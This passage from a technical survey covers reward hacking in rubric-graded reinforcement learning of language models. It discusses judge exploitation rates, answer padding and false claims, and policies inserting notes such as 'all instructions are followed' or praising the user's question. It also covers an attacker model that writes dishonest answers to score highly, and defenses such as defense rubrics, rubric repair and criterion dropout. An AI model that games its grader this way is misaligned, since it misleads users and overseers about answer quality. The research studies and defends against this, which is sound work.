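The o3 result may not generalize to other models. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (2026), vigji, a participant in an AI safety course, repeated the test on the open model Olmo 3 before and after reinforcement learning and did not find the effect. Olmo 3 and o3 differ in many ways, including their training tasks, so this doesn't refute the o3 result. It suggests that reinforcement learning with checkable rewards alone does not make every model reward-seeking.

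One possible explanation is the variety of the training tasks. *Physics of RL*, a post about a simple mathematical model, suggests that reward-seeking becomes more likely as tasks become more diverse, even if it is rare at the start. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, proposes a more formal way to measure which training pressures make a trait more common. These measurements could help test arguments like the one about variety.

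None of these studies tested rubric training separately, so applying the argument about variety to rubrics is an inference. A developer may write thousands of rubrics but use the same judge for all of them. In a batch of 120 prompts, knowing when a vomiting toddler needs a doctor helps with only a few, and a trick specific to one prompt's rubric can earn extra reward in only one group of answers. A trick that works on the judge can earn it in all 120 groups. Adding more rubrics might therefore make any particular criterion harder to exploit but increase the benefit of learning the judge's biases. Switching between judges could reduce that benefit, but only for biases they don't share, and judges from different companies often make the same mistakes.

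## Judge mistakes and missing criteria in rubric training

In ordinary rubric training, unlike in the experiments with planted biases, nobody knows in advance what the policy will exploit. When the reward rises but the answers don't improve, the judge may be crediting answers for things they don't contain, or the rubric may be missing a criterion.

In a May 2026 paper, Mahmoud and colleagues at the data company Scale AI measured both faults in the same training runs. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO on about 12,500 medical prompts or 19,800 science prompts, each with its own rubric, and used a weighted sum as the reward. For each subject, they did one run with a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, and one with a strong judge, GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI. All other settings were the same in the four runs.

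### Comparing the training judge with stronger judges

To find the judges' mistakes, the researchers had three stronger judges, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, grade the same answers against the same criteria. They used these reference judges only for measurement, not for training. All the judges received the same grading instructions, and the same formula combined their verdicts, so any difference in reward came from the verdicts.

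Every 25 training steps, the researchers computed an exploitation rate on 300 test prompts per subject. A criterion is newly credited if the training judge accepts it now but rejected it at the previous check. Then:

exploitation rate = weight of newly credited criteria that all three reference judges reject / weight of all newly credited criteria

Suppose the training judge at first credits an answer to the toddler question only for hydration advice. At the next check, it credits the policy's new answer for all four criteria, adding triage, warning signs and the disclaimer, which have a total weight of 8. If all three reference judges reject the triage, which has a weight of 5, the exploitation rate is 5/8, or 62.5%, but it is 0 if even one of them accepts it.

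| Run | Wrong credits before training, as a share of all verdicts | Exploitation rate during training |
|---|---|---|
| Medical, weak judge | 10.3% | Rose from 39% to 65% |
| Science, weak judge | 19.8% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| Medical, strong judge | 4.8% | 15–21%, no upward trend |
| Science, strong judge | 5.5% | 19–28%, no upward trend |

The two columns have different denominators, so most of the gap between 10.3% and 39% is not an effect of training. Suppose an untrained model's answers meet 30 of every 100 medical criteria, which is about the level in this study. The weak judge misses 6.8 of these 30 and wrongly credits 10.3 of the other 70, so it credits 33.5 in total. Its wrong credits are 10.3% of all verdicts, 15% of the unmet criteria and 31% of the credited criteria. Newly credited criteria are a still narrower group, and 39% of them were wrongly credited at the first measurement.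 The effect of training is the rise from 39% to 65%. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) tracks a related quantity, the overclaim fraction, which counts every criterion that the training judge accepts and a stronger judge rejects, not just the newly credited ones.

Even that rise has two possible causes. The policy may be producing more wrong credits, or it may be running out of real improvements. If there are ten wrong credits and fifteen correct ones early on, then ten wrong and five correct later, the rate rises from 40% to 67% although the number of wrong credits hasn't changed. Real improvement ran out in the weak medical run, where the reference judges' reward rose from 0.25 to 0.38 by step 250 and then stopped rising. But the training judge's reward kept rising, and the researchers report that the number of wrong credits also increased.

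HealthBench, graded by GPT-4.1, provides a separate check. The policy trained with the weak judge improved from 21.4% to 29.3% by step 200, then fell to 27.7% by step 450, losing about a fifth of its gain (the paper reports a quarter in its text but 19% in its table). The policy trained with the strong judge reached 31.9% at step 350 and was still at 31.6% at step 450. Larger policies, with 14 and 32 billion parameters, had the same problem. Their exploitation rate under the weak judge again started near 39% and rose by about 25 points, although they earned more reward from the reference judges.

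#### How good the reference judges are

The researchers compared all the judges with human experts on about 3,200 verdicts per subject. They scored the judges by macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for passes and for fails.

| Judge | Medical | Science |
|---|---|---|
| Three reference judges | 79.7–80.9 | 79.4–81.3 |
| Strong training judge | 80.2 | 80.1 |
| Weak training judge | 76.3 | 74.5 |

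The strong training judge agreed with the experts about as well as the reference judges did. So when the reference judges reject a credit it gave, either could be right, and some of the 15–21% may not be errors.

The researchers describe their exploitation rates as lower bounds, because a credit counts as wrong only if all three reference judges reject it. The rates may not be lower bounds if the three often make the same mistake. Each one agreed with the majority of the other two on 95% to 97% of verdicts, and judges from different companies often share errors. The experts also graded answers from GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo, not from policies trained against a judge.

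The contrast between the weak and strong judges is more convincing than any single rate because it appears in both subjects, in the HealthBench scores and, less strongly, in the comparison with experts. But each configuration had only one training run, so the results don't show how much the rates would vary by chance.

### What the judges wrongly credit

Across the four runs, the reference judges unanimously rejected 53,447 newly credited criteria. For each one, GPT-5.4 read the judges' explanations and wrote a sentence explaining why the training judge had failed. A smaller model then sorted these sentences into six types. The examples here are invented.

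| What went wrong | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Part of a compound criterion is missing | 32.9% | The criterion requires warning signs and a time limit, but the answer gives only the signs |
| Only the general topic matches | 21.1% | The criterion requires a warning about eight hours without a wet diaper, but the answer only mentions dehydration |
| The judge infers a claim that the answer doesn't make | 17.9% | The answer says "keep a close eye on her", and the judge credits advice to check for dehydration |
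| A required reason or qualification is missing | 16.6% | The answer recommends small sips but doesn't explain why |
| The answer has a related but different idea | 8.3% | The criterion requires rehydration solution, but the answer suggests a sports drink |
| The answer has too few items | 3.1% | The criterion requires three warning signs, but the answer gives two |

The weak judge made about seven times as many of these errors as the strong one, but each type of error made up nearly the same share of the total for both. These shares also barely changed during training or between subjects. Mahmoud and colleagues conclude that the errors are general weaknesses of grading with rubrics rather than of one model.

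The policies here seem to have written more and more text that almost met the criteria, unlike those in the previous section, which collapsed to a single word or opening phrase. However, the method could have hidden a trick that relied on specific wording, because GPT-5.4 was instructed to describe only the logical structure of each failure and never its content. A phrase that fooled the judge hundreds of times would have appeared as hundreds of cases of "inferred content" or "topic match".

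A developer can address the largest type of mistake fairly directly by splitting a criterion such as "gives warning signs and a time limit" into two and having a program require both, though the judge can still get either one wrong. Clearer instructions alone may not be enough, because the grading prompt in these runs already included an instruction to accept a criterion only if the answer met every part of it.

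### Finding the turning point without other judges

Running three leading models at every checkpoint is expensive. Mahmoud and colleagues therefore propose a measure that needs no judge, the self-internalization gap. They put the rubric in the policy's own instructions and sample ten answers to each of 300 prompts. They then calculate how probable the policy finds those answers when it can see the rubric and when it can't:

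gap = average log-probability per token without the rubric − average log-probability per token with it

Suppose the averages are −1.1 without the rubric and −0.8 with it, a gap of −0.3. If the first average later rises to −0.9 while the second stays the same, the gap shrinks to −0.1. A gap close to zero means that the policy, given only the prompt, tends to write what it would write if it could also read the rubric. The calculation doesn't use the training judge's verdicts, so a policy can't improve the gap merely by collecting false credits.

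In all four runs, the gap closely tracked the reference judges' reward (correlations of 0.91 to 0.97), and the two peaked within 100 steps of each other. The training judge's reward was highest at or near the end of every run, so it could not be used to decide when to stop. Across three policy sizes in the weak medical setting, a developer who stopped where the gap was best would have lost at most 0.13% on the reference judges' scale, compared with 0.45% to 1.81% for stopping where the training judge's reward was highest.

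Longer answers don't explain the match. Medical answers grew more under the weak judge (to 4.1 times their original length) than under the strong one (2.8 times), yet the gap stalled under the weak judge. The rubric-guided answers were also a good target for comparison. In medicine, the reference judges gave them 0.75 even before training, about twice the 0.38 that the policy reached without seeing the rubric. Part of this advantage is trivial, since many criteria state the fact that the answer should contain.

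The gap measures how close the policy is to answers that follow the rubric, so it can't show that the rubric rewards the wrong things. Under the strong judges, the gap kept improving until the end of training, but by then the answers had become worse in other ways.

### When the judge is right and the answer is still worse

In the other half of the study, the three reference judges compared responses to 500 prompts from the untrained model and from the policy trained in the medical run with the strong judge. They made each comparison once with the rubric and once without it. They preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts with the rubric, but preferred the untrained model on 78.4% without it. Both comparisons had a clear majority winner on 432 prompts. On 304 of these, the majority preferred the trained policy when using the rubric and the untrained model when not using it. The reverse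 happened on 8.

The judges without a rubric also rated the answers from 1 to 7:

| Quality | Untrained | Trained | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 | +1.07 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 | −0.15 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 | −0.85 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 | −1.10 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 | −2.91 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 | −1.02 |

A stronger training judge reduced this damage but didn't prevent it. In medicine, the overall rating fell by 2.26 points with the weak judge and by 0.95 with the strong one. In science, it fell by 1.65 with the weak judge and by 0.31 with the strong one. The science policy trained with the strong judge won only 37.6% of comparisons with its untrained version.

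The judges' instructions probably contributed to these results. The judges were told to pay special attention to factual errors and to score a long list with several errors below a short, accurate answer. That is reasonable for medical advice, but it makes a long answer more likely to lose. Ryu, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Eat Your Precision*, used the same instructions in later experiments on the same data, then tried a different set. One of their trained policies beat the untrained model 20.7% of the time under the first set and 88.6% under the second. They didn't report how a policy trained with an ordinary weighted sum did under the second set, so the 78.4% could be considerably lower with other instructions. The drop in factual correctness is harder to dismiss, because it appeared with all three reference judges.

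#### What the rubrics reward

Mahmoud and colleagues suspected that the rubrics mostly reward adding things. A language model sorted 12,956 criteria from 500 prompts into presence criteria, which reward an answer for containing something, such as a fact, a list or a disclaimer, and absence criteria, which require it to be free of something, such as errors or invented details. Criteria carrying 1.1% of the weight fitted neither kind.

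| Kind of criterion | Share of weight | Met before training | Met after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Presence, total** | **90.2%** | **27.6%** | **42.5%** |
| Specific facts | 49.4% | 21.1% | 33.7% |
| Lists of items | 17.9% | 28.0% | 46.1% |
| Style and communication | 11.3% | 54.2% | 59.9% |
| Safety disclaimers | 8.4% | 25.6% | 60.4% |
| Mention of a topic | 3.3% | 35.0% | 58.4% |
| **Absence, total** | **8.6%** | **51.6%** | **49.6%** |
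| Things to avoid | 5.0% | 59.4% | 53.0% |
| Correctness | 3.6% | 36.2% | 39.1% |

Disclaimers improved most, by 35 points, as expected from the arithmetic in the toddler example. Specific facts improved by less than 13 points, although they carried nearly six times as much weight.

The average answer grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters. The researchers also counted the claims in answers to 200 prompts at eight points in training, and compared only answers to the same prompt to control for differences in difficulty. Answers that met more presence criteria tended to contain more claims (a correlation of 0.44) and more false claims (0.20), but the share of claims that were false hardly changed (−0.01). A parent reading a longer answer would therefore see more false claims, mainly because the answer contained more claims overall.

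The drop in quality was smaller on HealthBench questions, where the overall rating fell by 0.24. A likely reason is that the answers to these questions grew less, to 1.7 times their original length. The researchers link the weaker effects on HealthBench to its more balanced rubrics, in which absence criteria have 22.5% of the weight. That can't explain the smaller drop in these ratings, because the policy hadn't trained on HealthBench's rubrics and the judges who gave the ratings didn't see them.

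### Missing penalties or a faulty sum

Mahmoud and colleagues attribute the damage to what the rubrics leave out. A rubric writer can list the facts an answer should contain, but not every way it can be misleading, padded or subtly wrong. The policy therefore earns points for adding material and seldom loses points when the additions make the answer worse. The researchers acknowledge that their evidence is correlational and suggest testing the explanation by adding penalties or changing the weights.

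*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* attributes the loss of appropriateness to the weighted sum rather than to missing penalties. Grouping alone recovered a third of the loss, and missing penalties can't account for that third. But ProRubric's further gains don't favor either explanation, because its failure clauses are themselves penalties. Judge mistakes may also have contributed. On about a quarter of the physicians' criteria, a judge from the same family as the training judge passed answers that DeepSeek-V4-Pro failed before training. That share rose to nearly half after training with the weighted sum.

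Ryu and colleagues ran the kind of test that Mahmoud and colleagues had suggested. They used the same untrained model and the same medical data, with Qwen3.6-35B-A3B as the training judge. One of their rewards added two general criteria to every rubric, that every part of the answer be necessary and that every claim be correct. Another increased the weight of the absence criteria. Their own method, FORK, changes what the reward measures. GPT-5.4 graded the results:

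| Reward | Wins against untrained model | Coverage of the rubric | Precision | Length (characters) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | | 22.6% | 46.6% | 2,432 |
| Weighted sum | 3.1% | 35.7% | 25.5% | 9,195 |
| Two general criteria added | 4.3% | 37.6% | 27.6% | 8,457 |
| More weight on absence criteria | 8.5% | 36.4% | 24.2% | 9,106 |
| FORK | 68.0% | 32.5% | 53.2% | 3,533 |

Precision is the share of an answer's sentences that are both necessary and factually correct. To decide which sentences are necessary, FORK gives each criterion one point of credit and divides it equally among the sentences that help to meet it. A sentence counts as necessary if its total credit reaches a threshold that the judge sets for the answer. Three sentences that all recommend fluids would get a third of a point each, so repetition makes a sentence less likely to count. The reward is the harmonic mean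 of precision and coverage:

reward = 2 × precision × coverage / (precision + coverage)

Suppose an answer has ten sentences, of which five are necessary and correct, and covers half of the rubric by weight. Precision and coverage are both 0.5, and so is the reward. The policy then adds a useful disclaimer and nine sentences of padding. Coverage rises to 0.6, but precision falls to 6/20, or 0.3, and the reward falls to 0.4. Under the weighted sum, the same change would raise the reward from 0.5 to 0.6.

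These results support the idea that penalties were missing, but the obvious ways of adding them barely helped. This is probably because two more criteria carry little weight in a long rubric and almost any long answer fails a criterion that requires every claim to be correct. Under such a criterion, deleting one of five false sentences would not raise the score, whereas with FORK each deletion raises the precision.

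The combining rule seems to have mattered less here. When Ryu and colleagues replaced the harmonic mean with a plain average, which lets high precision make up for low coverage, precision was 55.3% and coverage 26.2%. So the gain in precision didn't depend on the harmonic mean, though the policy covered less of the rubric without it. They don't give a win rate for this version. The two explanations are compatible. If padding isn't penalized and easy points can replace hard ones, both encourage long answers, and correcting either one should help.

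The win rate of 68.0% probably overstates FORK's advantage, because the judge's instructions emphasize accuracy and conciseness, which FORK also rewards. The advantage was smaller in science, where a version of FORK with slightly more emphasis on coverage won 61.5% of comparisons and the weighted sum won 38.6%. FORK also treats a sentence as necessary only if it helps to meet a criterion, so it would count a vital warning that the rubric's author forgot as padding. Under a weighted sum, such a warning would at least not lower the score.

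### Criteria added to stop known tricks

Before anyone had measured these faults systematically, developers noticed some in early training runs and added criteria to stop them. In *AdvancedIF*, He, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Meta's Llama 4 Maverick to follow complicated instructions. The reward was 1 if an answer met every criterion and 0 otherwise. The policy began to add statements such as "all instructions are followed", which misled the judge. When asked for jokes about numbers for a kindergarten class, one version followed nearly every joke with a note on how it met the requirements, then revised one joke and printed the whole set again.

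He and colleagues added two criteria to every rubric. One required an answer free of oddities such as long self-evaluations, and the other required a complete last sentence. They also trained the judge on human experts' verdicts, which raised its F1 score for agreement with people from 0.515 to 0.728. They report that the added criteria fully solved the problem, but their evidence is a comparison of sample answers, and they don't count how often the trick still occurred.

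Two extra criteria were enough here, but adding two hardly helped Ryu and colleagues. One difference is how the criteria are combined. With an all-or-nothing reward, an answer that fails either added criterion loses the whole reward, while in a weighted sum it loses a few points and can earn them back on other criteria. Another difference is that a judge can recognize a note praising the answer much more easily than a false medical claim.

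He et al. also compared ways of combining the criteria into one reward. The all-or-nothing reward led to 58.1% on their benchmark, and a reward equal to the share of criteria met led to 53.6%. An equal mixture of the two did worst, since its three category scores average 52.8%, but they report an overall score of 55.7% for it, which would suggest that results improve steadily as the reward gets stricter. The benchmark counts only answers that meet every criterion, which favors the all-or-nothing reward.

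Huang, Zhuang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Rubric Anchors*, used a similar veto. They trained a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model on writing, emotional support and instruction following, using more than 10,000 rubrics. In early runs, the policy quickly learned to exploit particular criteria. The researchers examined the answers with unusually high rewards, sorted the tricks into types and wrote a defense rubric for later stages of training. For creative and empathetic tasks, this rubric gives a reward of zero to any answer that opens with praise of the user's question or contains praise of the answer itself.

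They report that this prevented sudden jumps in reward and allowed longer training, but they give no figures comparing runs with and without it. The defense also covers only tricks that someone has already seen. A policy that pads its answers with plausible but unnecessary advice would pass.

Huang and colleagues describe the defense as a deterministic filter, but the version they print is a prompt for a language model to find the first sentence, decide whether it praises the question, and search the rest for favorable comments about the answer. A program could find the first sentence and search for words such as "great" or "excellent", but deciding whether "what a thoughtful thing to ask" is praise takes a learned predicate. The policy may therefore also be able to find wordings that the filter misses.

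## Rubrics that models write and revise

In most of the examples so far, developers fixed the rubric before training, and only the verdicts came from a neural network. Language models often write the rubrics too, and in some systems a model also revises them during training. Verdict-level analysis works on any written rubric, but someone still has to judge whether the rubric rewards the right things, and no one closely reads every rubric in a set of 20,000.

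### Questions that the evidence can't answer

*ImpossibleRubrics* (Qin, Xie and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models write sound rubrics for questions that the available evidence can't settle. Each of its 169 tasks pairs a few documents with a question worded to elicit a firm conclusion. The documents don't support one, so the only honest answer is that the evidence is missing or contradictory.

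The test has four roles:

- The generator reads the question and the documents and writes a rubric worth 100 points.
- The attacker reads the rubric and writes the highest-scoring answer it can, honest or not.
- The judge uses the rubric to score this answer and an honest answer prepared in advance.
- The oracle compares the attacker's answer with a certificate, which lists what an honest answer must say and what it must not claim. Only the oracle sees the certificate.

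Claude Opus 5 was both the attacker and the oracle, and Claude Haiku 4.5 was the judge. A rubric counts as exploited if

J(a\*) ≥ J(a₀) and H(a\*) = 0

Here a\* is the attacker's answer, a₀ is the prepared honest answer, J is the judge's score, and H is 1 if an answer complies with the certificate and 0 if it doesn't. A harsh rubric isn't exploited as long as the honest answer still scores higher.

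One task asks for the probability that ivermectin prevents certain COVID-19 outcomes, as a single percentage with no hedging. The documents report no trials on preventing infection and only very uncertain evidence about hospital patients, so they don't support any figure. A Claude Sonnet model wrote a rubric with 15 points for giving a percentage, 15 for not hedging, and 20 for answering 0.0% on the grounds that no trials exist. The attacker answered 0.0% and scored 100, while the honest answer, that the documents give no basis for an estimate, scored 36.

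Analyzing the rubric in advance could have revealed part of this problem. According to the rubric's notes, a refusal earns none of the first 30 points and at most partial credit on another 55, so any refusal must score below 70. But a reader would recognize this limit as a fault only if they already knew that refusing was the right response.

Qin and colleagues compared eleven generators, seven of which are in this table:

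| Source of the rubric | Exploited, 150 tasks | Exploited, 45 hard tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 8% | 36% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 10% | 42% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 13% | 67% |
| GPT-5.5 | 15% | 67% |
| DeepSeek V4-Flash | 17% | 69% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 18% | 98% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 26% | 82% |
| One generic rubric that penalizes hedging | | 64% |
| The task's certificate, turned into a rubric | | 0% |

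The hard tasks are those on which the attacker had already exploited at least two of three reference generators, so high rates are expected there. The attacker exploited none of the 45 rubrics based on certificates. This suggests that a sound rubric is possible when its author knows what an honest answer looks like, but the oracle used the same certificates, which favors this result. Seven of the eleven generators did no better than the generic rubric. Qin and colleagues suggest that specific criteria, such as "state the threshold", can show an attacker which unsupported claims to make.

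Whether a rubric can be exploited also depends partly on chance. When Claude Opus 4.8 wrote six rubrics for each of the 45 hard tasks, the attacker exploited some but not all of the six on 27 tasks. A developer who checks a sample of a model's rubrics therefore learns roughly how often they fail, but not whether a particular one is sound. Adding an instruction to reward faithful use of the evidence lowered the failure rates on the hard tasks from 36% to 22% for Opus 5, from 42% to 36% for GPT-5.6 Sol and from 67% to 49% for Sonnet 5. Only Sonnet 5's drop was larger than chance would easily explain.

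The absolute rates are much less certain than they appear in the table. When the researchers changed only the oracle, keeping the same 45 rubrics, attacks and judge scores, the exploitation rate was 33.3% with Claude Opus 5, 75.6% with GPT-5.6 Sol and 66.7% with Gemini 3.8 Flash. The other two oracles also flagged all 15 attacks that Opus flagged, but nobody has established which oracle is right about the rest. GPT-5.6 Sol also rejected three of the prepared honest answers, and a check found that these did conflict with the written certificates.

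The attacker also has an advantage over most policies in training because it can read the rubric. In a smaller test without an attacker, a Sonnet model wrote five answers to each of 18 hard tasks without seeing the rubric. It gave at least one honest answer on 13 tasks, and the highest-scoring answer was honest on all 13. This suggests the rubric works under light selection, but choosing the best of five answers applies far less pressure than hundreds of training steps.

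### Repairing a rubric before training

The same kind of attack can improve a rubric. In *Rubric Armor*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) start with a rubric that a model has written from the prompt alone, then alternate two steps:

1. In the attack step, a model writes an answer that should meet every criterion but fail the task. The judge confirms that the answer gets full marks. A separate quality judge, which doesn't see the rubric, confirms that the answer has the fault and that the fault does substantial harm.
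2. In the repair step, a model revises the rubric. The system accepts the revision only if the flawed answer now fails at least one criterion and a reviewing model agrees that the other valid criteria are intact.

The process ends after seven rounds, or after three rounds in a row without an accepted revision. In one example, the original rubric checked only that an answer named Paris as the capital of France, so an answer that also placed Paris in Asia got full marks. The repaired rubric also checked for this error.

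On nine sets of paired answers, the repaired rubrics scored the better answer higher 77.1% of the time, compared with 70.1% for the originals. When the attacker only described possible faults and wrote no answer, the figure was 71.7%. A written answer probably helps because the system can use it to test whether the fault is real and whether the repair works. The rubrics hardly grew, going from an average of 4.4 criteria to 4.7 on one group of tests.

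Yang and colleagues then trained three small Qwen models on 2,000 prompts. The repaired rubrics gave the best result on 13 of 15 measures, often by a small margin. The 7-billion-parameter model's length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval was 33.6% with the repaired rubrics, 32.4% with the next best kind of rubric, and 28.9% before training. Yang and colleagues regard these results as indirect evidence of less reward hacking.

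The acceptance test is fairly weak, because the flawed answer has to fail only one criterion. An answer that fails one of five equally weighted criteria still earns 0.8, so a policy can make up for the fault by meeting the other criteria. One model served as the attacker, the quality judge, the repairer and the reviewer, so a fault it doesn't recognize can survive every round. Still, the repaired rubric stays fixed during training, and a developer can read it and the record of attacks beforehand.

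### Telling the best answers apart

Most rubrics can distinguish a poor answer from a good one. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Chasing the Tail*, argue that training depends much more on whether the reward can distinguish a good answer from an excellent one. Their argument starts from a known result about training with a penalty for drift. If β is the penalty's coefficient, the ideal trained policy satisfies

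new probability of an answer ∝ old probability × exp(reward / β)

Suppose the true quality of the untrained policy's answers is spread evenly from 0 to 1. The training reward is also spread evenly from 0 to 1, but it may put the answers in a different order. If q(u) is the true quality of answers with training reward u, the average quality after training is

∫ q(u) exp(u/β) du / ∫ exp(u/β) du, with both integrals from 0 to 1

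With β = 0.1, an answer with reward 1 has about 150 times the weight of an answer with reward 0.5. The formula then gives these results:

| Error in the training reward | Average true quality after training |
|---|---|
| None | 0.90 |
| Ranks the worse half of answers in reverse order | 0.90 |
| Ranks the better half of answers in reverse order | 0.60 |

The untrained policy's average is 0.50. Mistakes about bad answers have almost no effect here, because the trained policy hardly ever writes those answers. But in this model the reward depends only on true quality, so it can't represent cases where a reassuring phrase gets some bad answers full marks while equally bad answers without the phrase score low.

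A policy rarely writes excellent answers early in training, so the researchers collected answers from stronger models. In each round, a program scores these answers with the current rubric and selects the top two. GPT-4.1 then identifies how they differ and adds or sharpens criteria to distinguish them. In one example, two strong answers about a patient with serious symptoms had tied. GPT-4.1 added a criterion requiring urgent imaging to confirm the diagnosis, and only one of them mentioned imaging.

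Rubrics written from the prompt alone led to a HealthBench score of 30.0%. Revising them over four rounds with a varied set of strong answers raised the score to 35.1%, while one round with two weaker answers gave 29.1%. The win rate against a stronger Qwen model on medical questions rose from 21.7% to 34.4%, but GPT-4.1 both wrote the rubrics and judged that comparison, so the HealthBench gain is better evidence. With the revised rubrics, quality still declined eventually in longer runs, but much later than with the original ones.

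Even the refined rubrics were not very accurate at comparing strong answers. Given two answers from the stronger Qwen model, they matched GPT-4.1's preference 47.9% of the time, up from 40.3% before refinement, with ties counted as errors. Refinement may also strengthen rubrics' tendency to reward extra material. The imaging criterion rewards mentioning one more thing, and only 6.6% of the refinements in medicine introduced penalties or prohibitions.

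### New criteria during training

A rubric written before training can only cover faults that a person or model has already thought of. Rezaei, Vacareanu and colleagues (2025), in *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons*, derive criteria during training from the policy's current answers. At each step, the current policy and a control policy each write eight answers to a prompt. The control is either the untrained model or the policy from the previous step. OpenAI's o3-mini compares the answers in pairs, lists differences that the rubric doesn't cover, and turns them into weighted criteria. After removing duplicates, the system adds about eight criteria to the human-written rubric and scores the answers with the longer list. The next time the prompt comes up, it starts again from the original rubric.

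One rubric for a chemistry question, for example, rewards mentioning that carbon dioxide turns limewater milky. Two answers mention this, but one adds an unnecessary remark about solubility. The original rubric scores them equally, but comparing the answers can reveal the difference.

The researchers justify the method with a bound. Suppose the true reward is a weighted sum over a complete list of criteria and the rubric contains only some of them. Then

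error in the training update ≤ G × total weight of the missing criteria

G measures how much the probabilities of answers change when the policy's parameters change. Adding a missing criterion lowers the bound. But the bound assumes that the judge's verdicts are right and that the rubric's criteria belong on the complete list and have the correct weights. If o3-mini adds a bad criterion, the error can grow.

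In training on general requests, the added criteria raised the AlpacaEval win rate from 46.4% to 55.0% when the control was the previous policy. Adjusted for length, the win rate rose only from 28.0% to 30.4%, so longer answers probably account for much of the gain. A fixed set of general criteria reached 30.3% on the adjusted measure. On GPQA-Diamond, where length matters less, the score was 36.2% with the human-written rubrics and 38.1% with the added criteria.

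For questions that require research, the rubric's author may also lack the necessary facts. Shao, Asai and colleagues (2025), in *DR Tulu*, trained an 8-billion-parameter model to search for sources and write reports with citations. Before training, their system searches the web for each question, and GPT-4.1 uses the results to write a set of criteria that stays in use throughout training. During training, GPT-4.1 also reads the policy's searches and answers, then proposes new positive criteria that reward useful information the policy has found and negative criteria that penalize bad behavior, such as copying sources word for word to get a better citation score.

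To limit the number of new criteria, a program removes any that give all the answers in a group the same score. It ranks the rest by the standard deviation of their scores and keeps those at the top.

Reinforcement learning raised the model's average over four benchmarks from 53.9 to 65.6. Training with only the initial criteria gave an average at most 2 points lower, so most of the gain didn't depend on changing them. The difference grew as training went on, as one would expect if fixed criteria gradually become outdated.

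Removing criteria that don't separate the answers makes sense for a single step, because GRPO ignores whatever all the answers have in common. Over a longer period it could be risky. If no current answer to the toddler question recommends an unsafe dose, a new criterion against unsafe doses doesn't separate the answers, and the program deletes it. If the policy later starts to recommend such doses, it loses no reward for them until GPT-4.1 writes the criterion again. Developers can avoid this by putting essential safety criteria in the permanent set.

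*Co-Evolving LLM Evaluators and Policies via DynamicRubric* (2026) requires above all that the evaluator distinguish between answers. The evaluator changes along with the sets of answers that occur in training, so that it can still tell them apart and focus on the comparisons that determine the next update. This should keep the policy learning, but the judge's verdicts can also differ because it is wrong about some of the answers.

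An experiment in *Rubric Dropout* tested POW3R, a method that gives more weight to criteria whose verdicts vary more within a group. A stronger judge gave the resulting policy an average of 27.0% on the hard part of HealthBench, compared with 28.2% for a policy trained with ordinary weights. With POW3R, the training judge also credited more criteria that the stronger judge rejected. One possible reason is that verdicts vary most on the criteria that a policy is just learning to game. The experiment was a single run with a simplified version of POW3R, so this evidence is tentative.

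### Leaving out criteria at random

In the main method of *Rubric Dropout*, a program removes a random share of each rubric's criteria at each training step, keeping at least three and writing no new ones. The method scores every answer in a group on the same remaining criteria so that the rewards are comparable. Evaluation still uses the full rubric, and the method needs no extra judge calls.

The researchers trained Qwen3 models of three sizes on medical and science rubrics, with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. Every 20 steps, both GPT-4o-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.6, a stronger judge that costs about 20 times as much, graded the policy on questions from other benchmarks. Without dropout, Sonnet's score for the largest medical policy rose to 31.2% around step 240 and then fell, while GPT-4o-mini's score kept rising, to 72%. A constant bias in either judge can't explain why the scores moved in opposite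 directions, but a bias that shifted as the policy's style changed could.

This table gives Sonnet's average scores, in percent, over steps 400 to 600. ResearchQA is a set of scholarly questions.

| Test and policy size | No dropout | About 30% dropped | About 50% dropped |
|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench-Hard, 8 billion | 28.2 | 29.2 | 30.1 |
| HealthBench-Hard, 4 billion | 23.2 | 23.9 | 26.2 |
| HealthBench-Hard, 1.7 billion | 16.3 | 18.0 | 16.3 |
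| ResearchQA, 8 billion | 50.4 | 56.8 | 57.4 |
| ResearchQA, 4 billion | 41.6 | 47.0 | 43.7 |
| ResearchQA, 1.7 billion | 34.4 | 36.8 | 37.8 |

The largest gains are 3 points in medicine and 7 in science, which the paper's summary gives as 3% and 7%. The paper recommends dropping 30% to 50% of the criteria. With 60% dropped, the largest medical policy scored 27.7, slightly below the result without dropout, possibly because too few criteria were left to cover what matters.

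Dropout mostly slows the decline and doesn't raise the peak by much. The largest medical policy's best score was 31.2 without dropout and 31.5 with half the criteria dropped. In science, the largest policy still fell 16.4 points from its peak with dropout, compared with 21.5 without it. A developer who could stop training at the right moment would therefore gain less from dropout than the table suggests. Nearly every figure comes from one run. The exception is the 3-point medical gain, where a second run with the same settings scored 23.1, about the same as no dropout. The science results are more convincing, since both dropout rates helped at all three policy sizes.

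#### Why the average reward doesn't change

It is puzzling that dropout has any effect. If all criteria have equal weight and the program keeps a fixed number of them, the average reward over all possible selections is exactly the reward from the full rubric. With unequal weights, the same is true of the points before division, apart from a constant factor that GRPO removes. The toddler rubric has four criteria, so keeping at least three means that the program drops one at a time:

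| Dropped criterion | Points for A (triage only) | Points for B (everything else) |
|---|---|---|
| Triage | 0 | 5 |
| Warning signs | 5 | 3 |
| Hydration advice | 5 | 3 |
| Disclaimer | 5 | 4 |
| **Average** | **3.75** | **3.75** |

Both answers score 5 points under the full rubric and average 3.75 with dropout, so dropout favors neither in the long run.

The paper's explanation is that dropout adds noise, and adds more of it to some answers than to others. Call the difference between an answer's points and the group's average its lead. If the program drops each criterion independently with probability f, then

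average lead = (1 − f) × lead under the full rubric

variance of the lead = f(1 − f) × (w₁²d₁² + … + wₖ²dₖ²)

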